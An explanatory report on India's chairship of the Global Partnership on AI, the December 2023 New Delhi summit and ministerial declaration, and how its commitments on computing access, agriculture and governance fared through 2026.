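# India's leadership of the Global Partnership on AI and the 2023 New Delhi summit

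## What GPAI was and how India came to chair it

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an international body in which governments and independent experts work to put agreed AI principles into practice. Fifteen members, including India, launched it in June 2020. India won the 2022 election for chair, served as incoming chair in 2023, hosted the annual summit in New Delhi that December and led the partnership in 2024. In July 2024, GPAI merged with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. The merged partnership kept the GPAI name and now has 46 member countries plus the European Union, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*.

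By the time India became chair, GPAI was a more modest body than its founders had planned, which limited what India could do in the role.

### A climate panel for AI, and the American objection

GPAI grew out of a proposal by Canada and France, which called for an "international study group" on AI on 7 June 2018, just before a G7 summit in Quebec. The *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2018) proposed that government experts work alongside scientists, companies and civil society in an independent group with a small permanent staff, which would become a global point of reference for research on AI and its effects. By December 2018 the group had a name, the International Panel on AI, and a draft mandate from the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, under which it would write reports and assessments at its members' request and help "guide AI policy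 development". *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020) reported that the panel was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body whose assessments helped build a consensus on the climate.

Canada held the G7 presidency in 2018, as the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) confirms. France hosted the G7 at Biarritz in August 2019, where, according to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, the leaders acknowledged the Canadian and French proposal. Brookings's *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) dates the two presidencies a year too early, to 2017 and 2018.

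The United States was the only G7 member to stay out. It had no quarrel with AI principles as such: Pressman and Lashinsky (2019), in *Data Sheet—Trump's Smart Move on Artificial Intelligence*, reported in May 2019 that the Trump administration had just signed up to the OECD's. These principles, the OECD Recommendation on AI, were the first intergovernmental standard on the subject, and GPAI later copied them word for word into an annex of GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022). They come in two halves. Five principles concern AI systems and the people who build and run them:

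- inclusive growth and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Five more concern governments, which should invest in research, foster shared data and infrastructure, write rules that leave room for experiments, prepare workers and co-operate across borders. Almost every sentence uses "should", but some are fairly specific. For example, a person harmed by an AI system should get enough plain information about its logic to challenge the result.

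The US government disliked the prospect of a second body. Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, told Simonite that the group "could be too heavy-handed" and that it seemed likely to duplicate the OECD's work. White House officials also feared harm to American technology firms, according to The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020), although the group would have no power to regulate companies. Cédric O, France's digital affairs minister, had warned that an American refusal would help China.

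By May 2020 the Americans were making the China argument themselves. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, announced in an op-ed that the G7's technology ministers would launch GPAI "together with other democratic countries" (White House, *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy*, 2020). He told the Associated Press that democracies needed shared principles to set against China's record of "twisting technology" (The Public's Radio, *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*). China was probably only part of the reason the US joined. An article on the site of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2020), a think tank with technology companies on its board, cites officials involved in the negotiations as saying that the US decided to join once it was clear that the OECD would host the secretariat. The foundation's president,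 Robert Atkinson, said in the same article that Washington thought it better to be "inside the tent". President Macron had announced the OECD's role in October 2019 (FCC Singapore), but the OECD (2020) was still finalising the arrangement on the day of the launch.

The US got much of what it wanted. According to Brookings, it backed the OECD as host and suggested the OECD's principles as GPAI's foundation. Brookings also attributes the change of name from "panel" to "partnership" to American membership, because the Trump administration wanted no echo of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. That may well have been the motive, but the order of events is wrong. Simonite was already using the new name in January 2020, months before the US joined, so if the name was a concession, Canada and France made it in advance.

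The G7 ministers agreed to the partnership on 28 May 2020, which Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020) treated as the formal launch. The full launch came on 15 June. The UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists the founders as the G7 countries, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea and the European Union. They set up four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, and asked the experts to look first at how AI could help with COVID-19.

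### Who decided what

India inherited a revised rulebook that ministers had approved in Tokyo on 22 November 2022. Membership carried no legally binding rights or obligations. GPAI was to concentrate on applying AI and carrying out the OECD principles "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy", and national defence was outside its scope. The heaviest penalty was expulsion, which required a written review and a two-thirds vote of ministers. GPAI had lost much of its 2018 mandate by then. Brookings reports that many experts had joined expecting to shape policy, while the US and some large European governments had insisted from the outset that policy was up to them.

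The GPAI Council, on which every member sat, held authority over the partnership and met in two forms. The Ministerial Council met once a year. It admitted new members, approved the themes for the experts' work and the creation of support centres, and could issue public statements. The Executive Council, made up of officials from the same governments, met three times a year and did most of the governing. It approved the budget and each year's projects, appointed the experts, opened and closed working groups, and instructed the secretariat. Most decisions needed the support of two-thirds of the members, but the Council voted only if somebody objected. In the written procedure, members normally had two weeks to object.

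The Steering Committee sat below the Council and had six government representatives and six experts. The Lead Chair's representative and the head of the expert group co-chaired it. The committee turned the experts' project proposals into an annual work plan and assigned experts to working groups. It also prepared decisions for the Council, where the experts had no vote.

The experts formed the Multistakeholder Expert Group. Each member government could nominate up to three, and other people could nominate themselves. All served as individuals, without pay from GPAI. There were about 150 experts in 2023, according to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report 2023* (2023); 56% came from science, 21% from industry and 2% from trade unions. They proposed projects and carried them out in the four working groups. The experts who produced each report were solely responsible for it, so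 a minister could welcome a report without agreeing with its contents.

Two separate staffs supported GPAI's work. The secretariat at the OECD worked for the governments. It prepared meetings and papers and ran the election of the chair, but had no part in the substance of the experts' work. The Expert Support Centres, which members set up at their own expense, worked for the experts. The Montreal centre supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, and the Paris centre, under the French computing institute INRIA, supported the other two, according to the summit website of IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme. At the IGF (2023), the UN's annual Internet Governance Forum, a Japanese official said that Japan had proposed a third centre in Tokyo. Alan Paic, the head of the secretariat, told the same session that the baseline money for projects had historically come from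 France and Canada. According to the OECD (2024), its agreement to host the secretariat was also with those two countries and was due to end in December 2023, just as India took the lead.

### Three years in the chair

Each year the Council elected a country by simple majority to a three-year term. The country served first as Incoming Support Chair, then as Lead Chair, and finally as Outgoing Support Chair, for a year each.

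The incoming chair's one real power was to propose the themes for the next year's work. It had to consult the other two chairs and consider the experts' suggestions, and the proposal then went through the Executive Council to the ministers. The Lead Chair presided over the Council in both its forms, could call extra meetings of the Executive Council, hosted the summit and spoke for the members in public, though "under the guidance of the Executive Council". It had no veto or second vote, so it had to rely on persuasion. The outgoing chair advised and kept a seat on the Steering Committee.

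Canada was the first chair, for 2020–21, according to Darpan's *PM warns of dangers of unchecked AI* (2020). France chaired in 2022, with Japan as incoming chair and Canada as outgoing chair, according to the ministers' declaration that ActuIA reproduced. India won the next election with more than two-thirds of the first-preference votes. Canada and the United States came next and took the two additional government seats on the Steering Committee, as Swarajya's *After taking over G20 presidency, India to assume the chair* reported from the ministry's release. *India to assume the Chair of Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (Singal, 2022) lists five government seats for 2022–23: Japan as Lead Chair, France as outgoing chair, India as incoming chair, and the two runners-up. The rulebook of 22 November has six, including one for an emerging or developing country, most likely because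 the revision added that seat after the election.

At GPAI's handover meeting in Tokyo on 21 November 2022, Japan took over from France as Lead Council Chair, and India moved into the incoming seat that Japan had just left. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's junior minister for electronics and IT, attended by video. Much of the Indian press misreported the handover. Outlook Business' *India To Take Over Chair Of Global Partnership On AI For 2022-23* (2022) is typical: its headline gives India the chair for the coming year, but the article names Japan as Lead Council Chair. The confusion began with the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which ran India's chair. Its release, as printed in Indian Bureaucracy's *India takes over as Council Chair of Global Partnership on AI*, said India "today assumed the Chair" in a "symbolic takeover from France". A year later, Access Partnership's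 *Access Alert* (2023) still gave India the presidency for 2022–23. The government's own page, Digital India's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, has the correct sequence, with India as incoming chair in 2023, lead chair in 2024 and outgoing chair in 2025.

Yoichi Iida, the Japanese official who spoke at the IGF, explained that a country hosts the GPAI summit on the first day of its term as Lead Chair. Japan's year therefore began with the Tokyo summit in November 2022, and India's began with the New Delhi summit in December 2023.

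### What India wanted, and its year in waiting

Digital India described India as one of the largest economies of the Global South and a leader in the AI race. India was also about to assume the G20 presidency, so chairing GPAI gave it a second international platform at almost the same time. In Tokyo, Chandrasekhar promised to work with the other members on a framework for using AI for the good of citizens and consumers, with "adequate guardrails to prevent misuse and user harm". The next day, India urged the members to develop common rules and guidelines on data governance, Singal (2022) reported in *Work together on framework to prevent user harm*.

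That was a lot to ask of GPAI, because the rules ministers approved that same day steered it away from making norms. The same mismatch appeared in October 2023, when two MeitY officials presented India's plans at the IGF. Kavita Bhatia, who coordinated the ministry's work on emerging technologies, wanted GPAI to become the point of contact for information, standards and frameworks on AI, as the World Health Organization is for health. GPAI could have collected information for the world under its existing rules. Setting standards would have needed a different mandate, and the governments that had kept GPAI out of policy from the start would have had to agree to it.

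The offer to developing countries fitted the mandate better. Bhatia said that India would promote fairer access to computing power, datasets and software testbeds for countries that lack them, and would try to widen the membership. Abhishek Singh, who headed IndiaAI, argued that a few companies and countries held too much of the technology, and that low- and middle-income countries stood to gain most from uses such as detecting tuberculosis. He offered India's population-wide public digital systems as a model for other countries. Introducing themes for its term was the one formal power India had as incoming chair, and Singh named "collaborative AI" as one of them. He asked whether members might share computers and datasets. Paic backed the idea, arguing that a few large private companies did much of the research while public money was scattered across countries.

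Membership expanded more slowly. When a Peruvian in the audience asked how a country could join, Paic answered that the 2023 intake had closed and the next would open in 2024.

Most of India's practical work that year went into four public meetings, called convenings, one for each GPAI working group. Experts presented their projects, and people from industry and the wider AI field told them what they wanted from GPAI. Bhatia reported in October that the convenings on data governance, commercialisation and responsible AI had taken place. The fourth, on the future of work, followed in early November, as Houde (2023) recorded for the Montreal centre in *Recent participations of the CEIMIA team*. The convenings helped address an old complaint that few people outside GPAI knew what its experts produced, though neither Bhatia nor Houde mentions any project that changed as a result.

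GPAI's experts and its two support centres, not India, organised the year's other large event, an "innovation workshop" in Montreal on 25 and 26 September 2023. About 80 people from 18 countries attended, according to GPAI's annual report, and they produced 44 proposals, which centred on education, safety, awareness, standards, and the assessment and performance of AI. The organisers dropped a session on climate change because too few people signed up. One of the five projects that the experts drew from the workshop, a scheme for coordinating access to computing power, was close to India's theme. The experts offered it to any government willing to adopt it, since it needed money beyond what Canada and France already provided.

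## The December 2023 summit and the people who led it

India hosted the summit from 12 to 14 December 2023 at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi. GPAI's governments and experts held their annual meetings, the most important of them in private. At the same time, MeitY ran a much larger public conference and trade show about AI.

### Three days at Bharat Mandapam

GPAI's (2023) programme lists four of the partnership's own meetings as invitation-only. The Executive Council met for three hours on the first evening, right after the opening ceremony, which gave officials a last chance to settle open points before their ministers met. The experts held their yearly plenary the next morning and looked back at the Montreal workshop. The Ministerial Council met that afternoon. It was scheduled for three hours, but Rajeev Chandrasekhar told reporters that it took four and a half, according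 to Rediff's *Global Partnership on AI Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023). The Steering Committee met on the last day.

Each of the four working groups also had a session. The hosts arranged 26 side events, and GPAI's experts ran nine more. The organisers counted only "around 30 sessions" in their closing release, which India Education Diary published as *Three-Day GPAI Summit concluded today at Bharat Mandapam!* (2023). The programme lists 43, not counting the ceremonies, so the organisers probably left out the experts' nine.

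Most side events were general panels on subjects such as health care, farming, climate, skills and intellectual property, and the organisers streamed the public ones live. A few dealt directly with GPAI, including a session on Collaborative AI for Global Partnership (CAIGP), India's name for the sharing of computers and datasets that Abhishek Singh had suggested at the IGF. The session's stated aim was to discuss how governments could use bodies such as GPAI to pool the resources that AI innovation needs. In their account of it, the organisers wrote mainly about speech recognition for Indian languages and about Bhashini, the government's language system, and reported no agreement to share anything.

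The "pitch fest" addressed GPAI's shortage of project money. Experts were to present their projects to donors, and a jury heard ten pitches, including one on AI's effects on Latin American workers. The organisers did not name any project that found a backer. They also held a contest for startups, the AI Gamechangers, in which a jury of officials, investors and the head of GPAI's expert group picked six winners from ten finalists. A separate prize went to young people.

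More than 100 AI startups exhibited at the expo, according to the organisers. Informatics' *GPAI 2023* (2024), from the government's IT centre, gives 150, but that figure includes large technology companies. The organisers reported more than 22,000 attendees, more than 15,000 of them online, so at most about 7,000 attended in person. Informatics gives the same totals, but it is also a government publication, so it hardly counts as an independent check.

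The best-known foreign guests came from governments and the UN. Hiroshi Yoshida, a vice-minister at Japan's communications ministry, represented the outgoing chair and spoke at the opening. He argued that because AI affects everyone, companies, researchers and civil society should take part in governing it. Viscount Camrose, the British minister for AI, joined Yoshida and Chandrasekhar for a public conversation on safe and trusted AI. Britain had hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park the month before, and the New Delhi programme included a private follow-up to it. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, gave the main speech at a session on regulation that included people from Google, Microsoft, the OECD and the Council of Europe. According to the organisers, speakers at the session pressed for AI regulation within six months.

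The same release lists ten "major outcomes". Only one of them, the declaration, was an agreement among GPAI's members. Most of the others concern India's standing or the event's opportunities for exhibitors, and one reads "India Shines as Global Hub for AI Innovation".

### What Modi proposed

Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened the summit on the evening of 12 December, after walking through the expo. Much of his speech, available in full as PMIndia's *PM's address at the inauguration of GPAI Summit 2023* (2023), was about India's own plans. He promised a national AI mission that would build up computing capacity for startups and researchers. He also warned that AI could play "the greatest role in destroying the 21st century", and mentioned deepfakes, data theft and terrorists with AI-equipped weapons.

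Modi's main proposal was a global framework for the ethical use of AI. He compared it to existing agreements and protocols on other international issues, so he seems to have meant something that governments would negotiate and then apply at home. He wanted it finished "within a given time limit" but did not give a date or say who would draft it or whether it would be binding. GPAI was poorly suited to the task because of its limited mandate, and Modi addressed his appeal to the whole world. Earlier that year India had proposed a framework for AI governance to the G20, whose leaders, by his account, reaffirmed their commitment to the existing AI principles.

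Modi wanted the framework to include protocols on the testing and deployment of "high-risk or frontier AI tools", frontier tools being the most advanced of their day. Developers would presumably have to pass agreed tests before releasing a product. He did not define either category, say who would run the tests or explain what would happen to a tool that failed. Later in the speech he asked the experts how much testing a tool should have before it goes on the market and which datasets to use, both questions that a protocol would have to answer. In its release about the speech, the Prime Minister's Office changed "testing and deployment" to "testing and development" (PMIndia, 2023). Rules on development could apply while a company is still building a tool, rather than when it puts the tool into use.

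Modi asked whether software could mark information or a product as AI-generated, so that people who use it know its limitations. Such a watermark can be a visible label or a hidden signal that other software detects. He did not say which he preferred, whether companies would have to add it, or how to stop people from removing it.

India has since taken some steps towards visible labels. In February 2026 it amended its IT rules to define AI-generated content, and platforms must now remove such content within three hours when a court or competent authority flags it, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). The government has also proposed labels that stay on screen for as long as the content does.

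Modi framed the audit as a question too, asking experts in India's central and state governments whether they could set up a mechanism that sorts AI tools into red, yellow or green "based on their capabilities". He did not explain what the colours would mean in practice, such as whether red would mean a ban or only closer supervision. He also did not say who would audit the tools or whether a tool would need a new rating after each update. Another drawback of sorting by capability is that a powerful general-purpose model would get the same colour whether a school used it for lessons or a criminal used it for fraud.

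So only the framework and its testing protocols were firm proposals to other countries. The speech gave GPAI members little they could vote on the next day.

### Who chaired the ministers' meeting

GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) states that the Ministerial Council approved it on 13 December, at the council's fifth meeting. Rajeev Chandrasekhar most likely chaired that meeting, though the evidence is indirect.

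The Lead Chair presides, and according to Yoichi Iida, India had taken over that role the day before. However, on 12 December the Prime Minister's Office still described India as the "current incoming Support Chair", and the declaration, as quoted in The Assam Tribune's *GPAI member countries adopt New Delhi declaration on AI, its responsible use* (2023), credits "Japan as the 2023 Lead Chair". If Japan kept the lead until the summit ended, Yoshida would have presided.

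The precedent from the 2022 Tokyo summit favours India. Japan had just taken the lead then, and one of its junior ministers, Kunimitsu, chaired the ministerial council, according to *GPAIサミット2022結果概要*, the Japanese Cabinet Office's summary of the summit's results. The declaration's thanks to Japan are for the year just ended, and the Prime Minister's Office introduced Yoshida as the minister of the outgoing chair.

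Among the Indian ministers, Chandrasekhar is the most likely to have chaired the 2023 ministerial council. He announced the result to the press, with Yoshida, Camrose and the French minister Jean-Noël Barrot present, according to Outlook India (2023). India's junior IT minister, by then Jitin Prasada, chaired the next council in July 2024 (Press Information Bureau, *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024*, 2024).

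### India's ministers and officials

A cabinet minister heads MeitY, with a minister of state below him and a secretary as the top civil servant. Ashwini Vaishnaw was the cabinet minister throughout India's time as incoming and lead chair, and still is. He also ran the railways and a third ministry, and seems to have left most of the GPAI work to his juniors. Just before the summit, he said that the world's thinking on AI was converging and that people saw the need for "certain guardrails", according to CIOTechOutlook's *India In Talks on Ethical AI use and Guardrails* (2023). In GPAI's report on the July 2024 summit, he wrote that no country could work out the responsible use of AI alone.

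By June 2026 Vaishnaw was considering a new law in India because the country's IT law long predated the current wave of AI. On 8 October he promised a consultation paper within a month. It had not appeared by 6 December, and MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

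Chandrasekhar was minister of state for electronics and IT until 2024, and the public face of India's year as incoming chair. In his Tokyo speech, he had called for guardrails and described the "modern cyber laws" India was building, as OpenGov Asia reported. At the summit, he talked more about using AI than restraining it, and presented its uses in health care, farming and translation as an extension of India's public digital systems.

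Prasada had taken over the post by July 2024, along with a junior post at the commerce ministry. That month he spoke about promoting AI and did not discuss regulation. He said India should make AI that works for India, and that other countries might then want to copy it. He was still minister of state in February 2026, when he appeared beside Vaishnaw at the close of another AI summit in New Delhi, according to NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes at Bharat Mandapam* (2026).

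S. Krishnan, the secretary, provided continuity among the civil servants and still held the post on 4 December 2026, as IANS's *India must move early on physical AI, robotics to build deep-tech edge* (2026) shows. He sat on the awards jury, spoke on the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, and closed the summit. In July 2024 he described AI regulation as unfinished worldwide and said the Global South could still have a say in it. Two years later he was more definite, telling reporters that existing law had coped with early problems such as deepfakes, but that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". He wanted safeguards that do not stifle innovation, and pointed out that even the United States was now regulating access to some frontier models, according to Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026).

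Abhishek Singh, an additional secretary, ran much of the chairship. He served on the awards jury and summed up the three-day summit at the closing ceremony. In 2024 he said India was working with the members, the OECD and developing countries on GPAI's future. He stressed that governance should involve companies and researchers as well as governments.

Kavita Bhatia led the ministry's emerging technologies division and coordinated the work at a more technical level. She introduced the closing ceremony. At the IGF, she had proposed that GPAI take on a role in standards, which was the most ambitious plan any of the six had for the partnership.

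### IndiaAI and the ministry

IndiaAI sits under MeitY, and their leadership overlapped during the chairship. Besides running IndiaAI and serving as additional secretary, Singh headed the Digital India Corporation, also under MeitY, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI* (2023).

The AI mission that Modi promised in December became the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, when the government approved it with a budget of 1.25 billion dollars. It has seven parts:

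- computing capacity
- foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products
- datasets
- applications
- skills
- finance for startups
- safe and trusted AI

Six of the seven are about building an AI industry and using its products. The parts on computing and datasets would do within India roughly what CAIGP was meant to do among GPAI's members, but with a budget.

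The mission's leadership has since changed. Saurabh Vijay, who also heads the agency that issues India's national identity numbers, became its chief executive in June 2026, according to Webindia123's *UIDAI CEO Saurabh Vijay takes charge as CEO of IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Sudeep Shrivastava, a joint secretary at MeitY, became chief operating officer, so a ministry official still runs the mission day to day. By September 2026 an Abhishek Singh was running the National Testing Agency, according to IANS's *NTA chief Abhishek Singh proposes BRICS cooperation to tackle AI challenges* (2026), and he may well be the same man.

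## What the 2023 declaration says and what became of its promises

GPAI's ministers approved the 14-paragraph declaration on 13 December 2023 under the official title *2023 Ministerial Declaration*. Chandrasekhar and the press called it the "New Delhi Declaration", a name that people also use for three other documents.

| Date | Who adopted it | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | G20 leaders | The G20's whole agenda, including a passage on AI |
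| December 2023 | GPAI ministers | GPAI's principles, priorities and role |
| July 2024 | GPAI ministers | GPAI's merger with the OECD's AI work |
| February 2026 | Participants in the AI Impact Summit | Voluntary schemes for spreading the benefits of AI |

The OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists the December 2023 and July 2024 texts as GPAI's. The 2026 New Delhi declaration came from a separate series of summits that began at Bletchley Park and continued in Seoul and Paris (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). It also has many more backers. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. The backers include China and Russia, which did not belong to GPAI in 2023.

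### What the ministers committed themselves to

In some paragraphs of the 2023 declaration the ministers "affirm" a commitment, while in others they use the weaker verbs "support", "acknowledge" or "note". They set no deadlines, promise no money and put nobody in charge of carrying out the declaration.

The ministers began by reiterating their "unwavering commitment" to the OECD Recommendation on AI and to values such as human rights, democracy and privacy. They also committed to advancing safe AI "within our respective jurisdictions", using regulations, policies or standards "as appropriate", so each government could still decide whether to regulate.

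Ministers' most practical commitment was to help sustain the GPAI experts' projects by adopting relevant ones and publicising the results. Canada and France had paid for most projects until then, so adoption by other governments could have helped considerably. However, each country only had to adopt projects that suited its own "contexts and priorities".

After welcoming the growth and jobs that advanced AI might bring, the ministers listed its risks in paragraph 6: misinformation and disinformation, unemployment, a lack of transparency and fairness, and threats to intellectual property, personal data, human rights and democracy. GPAI was to respond with applied projects on social problems, and the ministers said that societies would also need "equitable access to resources".

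Paragraph 7 covers CAIGP, India's plan for sharing computing power, diverse datasets, algorithms, software and testbeds. GPAI's ministers said only that they "support the intention of India" to promote collaboration by supporting projects that aim to promote fairer access, which did not commit any member to share resources. Any sharing also had to comply with intellectual property and data protection law.

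In paragraph 8, the ministers again "support" the joint development of skills, infrastructure, policies, "risk management frameworks and governance mechanisms", including in low- and middle-income countries. The paragraph does not name anyone to develop or pay for them.

Agriculture did better, because in paragraph 9 the ministers "embrace" AI for sustainable agriculture as "a new thematic priority for GPAI". They had the formal power to approve themes, so this was a decision and not just encouragement for India. They wanted AI to raise production, improve soil, help farmers cope with drought and floods, and include agricultural workers.

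In paragraph 12 of the declaration, the ministers acknowledged GPAI's "contribution" to the G20 declaration, the Bletchley Declaration and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The Bletchley text does not mention GPAI. In paragraph 13, the ministers committed themselves to GPAI's "independent and unique identity" and to making it a "nodal initiative", or hub, for global cooperation. In paragraph 14, they also committed to a more diverse membership, with a focus on low- and middle-income countries. The rest of the declaration is mostly thanks, including to India for the meetings it convened.

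### What the minister told the press

Chandrasekhar made the result sound bigger, saying that the declaration would put GPAI "at the front and centre of shaping the future of AI" and that members would create applications together in healthcare, agriculture and other fields. He promised that the benefits would reach the Global South. Rediff Money's *Global AI Partnership Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023), a news agency account of his briefing, reported that members had pledged to create a "global governance framework for safe and trusted AI".

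Jain reported in *GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence* that the declaration's text was not yet public and that the newspaper could not get a copy, although news agencies were already quoting from it.

The declaration does not mention healthcare or use the term "Global South". It sets no global rules, and its only commitment on regulation concerns what each government does at home. The ministers also left out the watermark and colour-coded audit that Modi proposed.

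The minister's account still has some merit. All 28 member countries and the EU accepted the text, although GPAI's rules normally required only two-thirds support. The discussion lasted four hours according to Jain and about five according to Lokmat Times. Some of these governments had insisted for years that GPAI keep out of policy, yet they now agreed that it should play "a key role in global cooperation on AI innovation and governance". That wording and the reference to "governance mechanisms" in paragraph 8 gave Chandrasekhar some grounds for talking about governance. "Global South" is also a fair paraphrase of "low and middle-income countries".

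He mentioned healthcare only as an example in his remarks, but India followed it up. The ministry held a consultation in June 2024 and a GPAI meeting on global health that July, where participants recommended better health datasets, regular audits of AI models and a guide to using AI in healthcare. MeitY's *GPAI Convening on Global Health and AI* (2024) calls global health "a thematic priority for GPAI", a status that the 2023 declaration gave only to agriculture.

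On governance, though, Chandrasekhar went well beyond the declaration's text. GPAI had a role in cooperation but still lacked a mandate to write rules. It is difficult to establish how hard India pushed for more, because the OECD's list of declarations links to a summary record of the ministers' meeting in Belgrade in December 2024 but only to the declaration itself for New Delhi in 2023.

Later events also count against his version. Chandrasekhar expected members to work out broad principles and guardrails over the following months, possibly for discussion at a mid-term meeting. Jain reported that a task force or smaller group would do the work. The mid-term meeting took place in July 2024, but its declaration (GPAI, 2024) contains no such guardrails. The only small working group it mentions dealt with the future of GPAI.

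### Two lists of risks, six weeks apart

Britain's summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023 had also produced a declaration. Twenty-eight countries and the EU took part, including 18 of GPAI's 29 members, among them India and the United States. Many of the same governments therefore approved two quite different accounts of what could go wrong with AI.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) focuses on "frontier" AI, mainly general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. The signatories worried that people might deliberately misuse these systems, or that the systems might not act as humans intend. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They said developers of unusually powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility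 to make them safe, including by testing them. They also agreed to support an international network of safety research.

GPAI's list omits cyberattacks, biotechnology, loss of control and catastrophe, and its ministers did not ask developers to test anything. The list includes unemployment, intellectual property and threats to democratic values, which the Bletchley signatories did not list as risks. China's presence at Bletchley may be why their declaration omits democracy. Both texts cover disinformation, fairness, privacy and the needs of developing countries.

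The Bletchley signatories argued that the dangers of frontier models are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what the models can do. They thought it urgent to study those dangers because AI was changing quickly and investment was accelerating. There is also a case for giving special weight to even an unlikely catastrophe, because governments may have no chance to correct their mistakes afterwards.

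The best argument for the New Delhi emphasis is that most governments face more immediate questions than frontier risks. The OECD's *Turning AI ambition into action*, written for the 2026 summit, accepts that frontier risks are critical but asks whether AI will also improve healthcare and education and create enough decent jobs. Disinformation and job losses can hurt countries that have no frontier developer. GPAI was also set up to run applied projects, and the ministers wanted to avoid duplicating other forums' work.

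Those are good reasons for GPAI to spend its limited money on everyday uses of AI, but weaker reasons for leaving the gravest dangers off a list of risks from "advanced AI systems", since mentioning them would have required no funding. GPAI's ministers partly corrected this in July 2024, when they added safety, security and "potential malicious uses" to their list, along with risks to children and the environment, but they still did not mention loss of control or catastrophic harm.

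### The plan to share computers and data

India described CAIGP as more firmly established than it was. According to MeitY's *Report on GPAI Sustainable Agriculture Convening* (2025), India proposed CAIGP and sustainable agriculture as new themes, and GPAI put both on its agenda. The declaration, however, makes only agriculture a GPAI priority and presents CAIGP as something India intends to pursue.

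At home, India set aside nearly half of the IndiaAI Mission's budget for computing capacity, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Carnegie cites an internal ministry document that lists two aims, meeting growing local demand and providing affordable computing in key sectors. The mission has since brought more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, into a common facility, according to Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*.

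The main follow-up to CAIGP was a 90-minute session on 3 July 2024, at India's mid-year summit. According to IndiaAI's (2024) agenda, the session was meant to identify institutional mechanisms for opening up AI resources through GPAI and to work out who would be responsible for what. The speakers included Indian officials, the OECD's science and technology director, and representatives of Nvidia, AMD, Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft, which are among the companies that control computing power.

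The discussion was much more general than the agenda. Jaya Jagdish of AMD wanted governments to help smaller firms get computing power, and the investor Anirudh Suri said companies with computing resources should open them to researchers and startups in the Global South. Annabelle Lee of Amazon cited Sea Lion, a language model for South-East Asia, as an example of what partnerships can do. Mathieu Marcotte, from GPAI's support centre in Montreal, saw a gap between the solutions people agree on and those they carry out, which he blamed on political unwillingness and too little support for developing countries. He suggested starting with very small projects.

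GPAI's report on the summit does not mention a specific mechanism, a budget or an offer from any of the companies. Under "outcomes", it says the session brought people together "to identify mechanisms to overcome the global AI divide", which repeats the agenda's stated aim almost word for word.

The July 2024 declaration does not mention CAIGP. In Belgrade that December, GPAI's (2024) ministers listed "strategies to bridge global AI divides" in infrastructure, data and resources as a subject for analysis and best practice. By February 2026, GPAI's (2026) council was planning live data on countries' computing capacity and a toolkit to help governments with AI policy, but its key projects did not include pooling resources. None of these documents records a member giving another member computing time, a dataset or a testbed under CAIGP.

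The idea came back at the AI Impact Summit the same month. In a section on "democratizing AI resources", the summit's declaration says the participants "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework meant to promote access to basic AI resources and support local innovation. The charter is probably the closest thing to a successor to CAIGP, although the declaration does not mention CAIGP. About three times as many countries backed the 2026 declaration as backed the 2023 one, but "take note of" is even weaker than the "support" that GPAI's ministers gave India in 2023.

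The participants also took note of a network of scientific institutions that would pool AI research capabilities among its members. This is closer to what Abhishek Singh proposed in 2023, but joining is voluntary.

Some people at the summit doubted that diffusion would be enough. At a session on computing for public-interest AI, Vilas Dhar compared diffusion to trickle-down economics and called for institutions to intervene actively, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*. Shikha Gitau said that Africa needed 2.5 million hours of GPU time a year but had access to only 5% of that. Martin Tisné warned against building data centres that would be underused, and preferred to invest in open-source software and data sharing that protects privacy. More than two years after the GPAI declaration, participants were still discussing how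 to share computing resources. The session also launched a working report on opening up these resources, according to Digital India's *AI Resources Must Be Directed Towards Clearly Defined Public-Interest Outcomes*.

### Agriculture after the declaration

Farming was a new priority for ministers, but GPAI's experts had been working on it since February 2022. GPAI's *Broad Adoption of AI by SMEs in the Agriculture and Farming Sector* (2025) describes a project to collect five years of examples of AI in farming and put them on a web portal, so that independent farmers and cooperatives could see which uses might benefit them. Inma Martinez, who co-led the project, later became head of GPAI's expert group and spoke at the farming session in July 2024.

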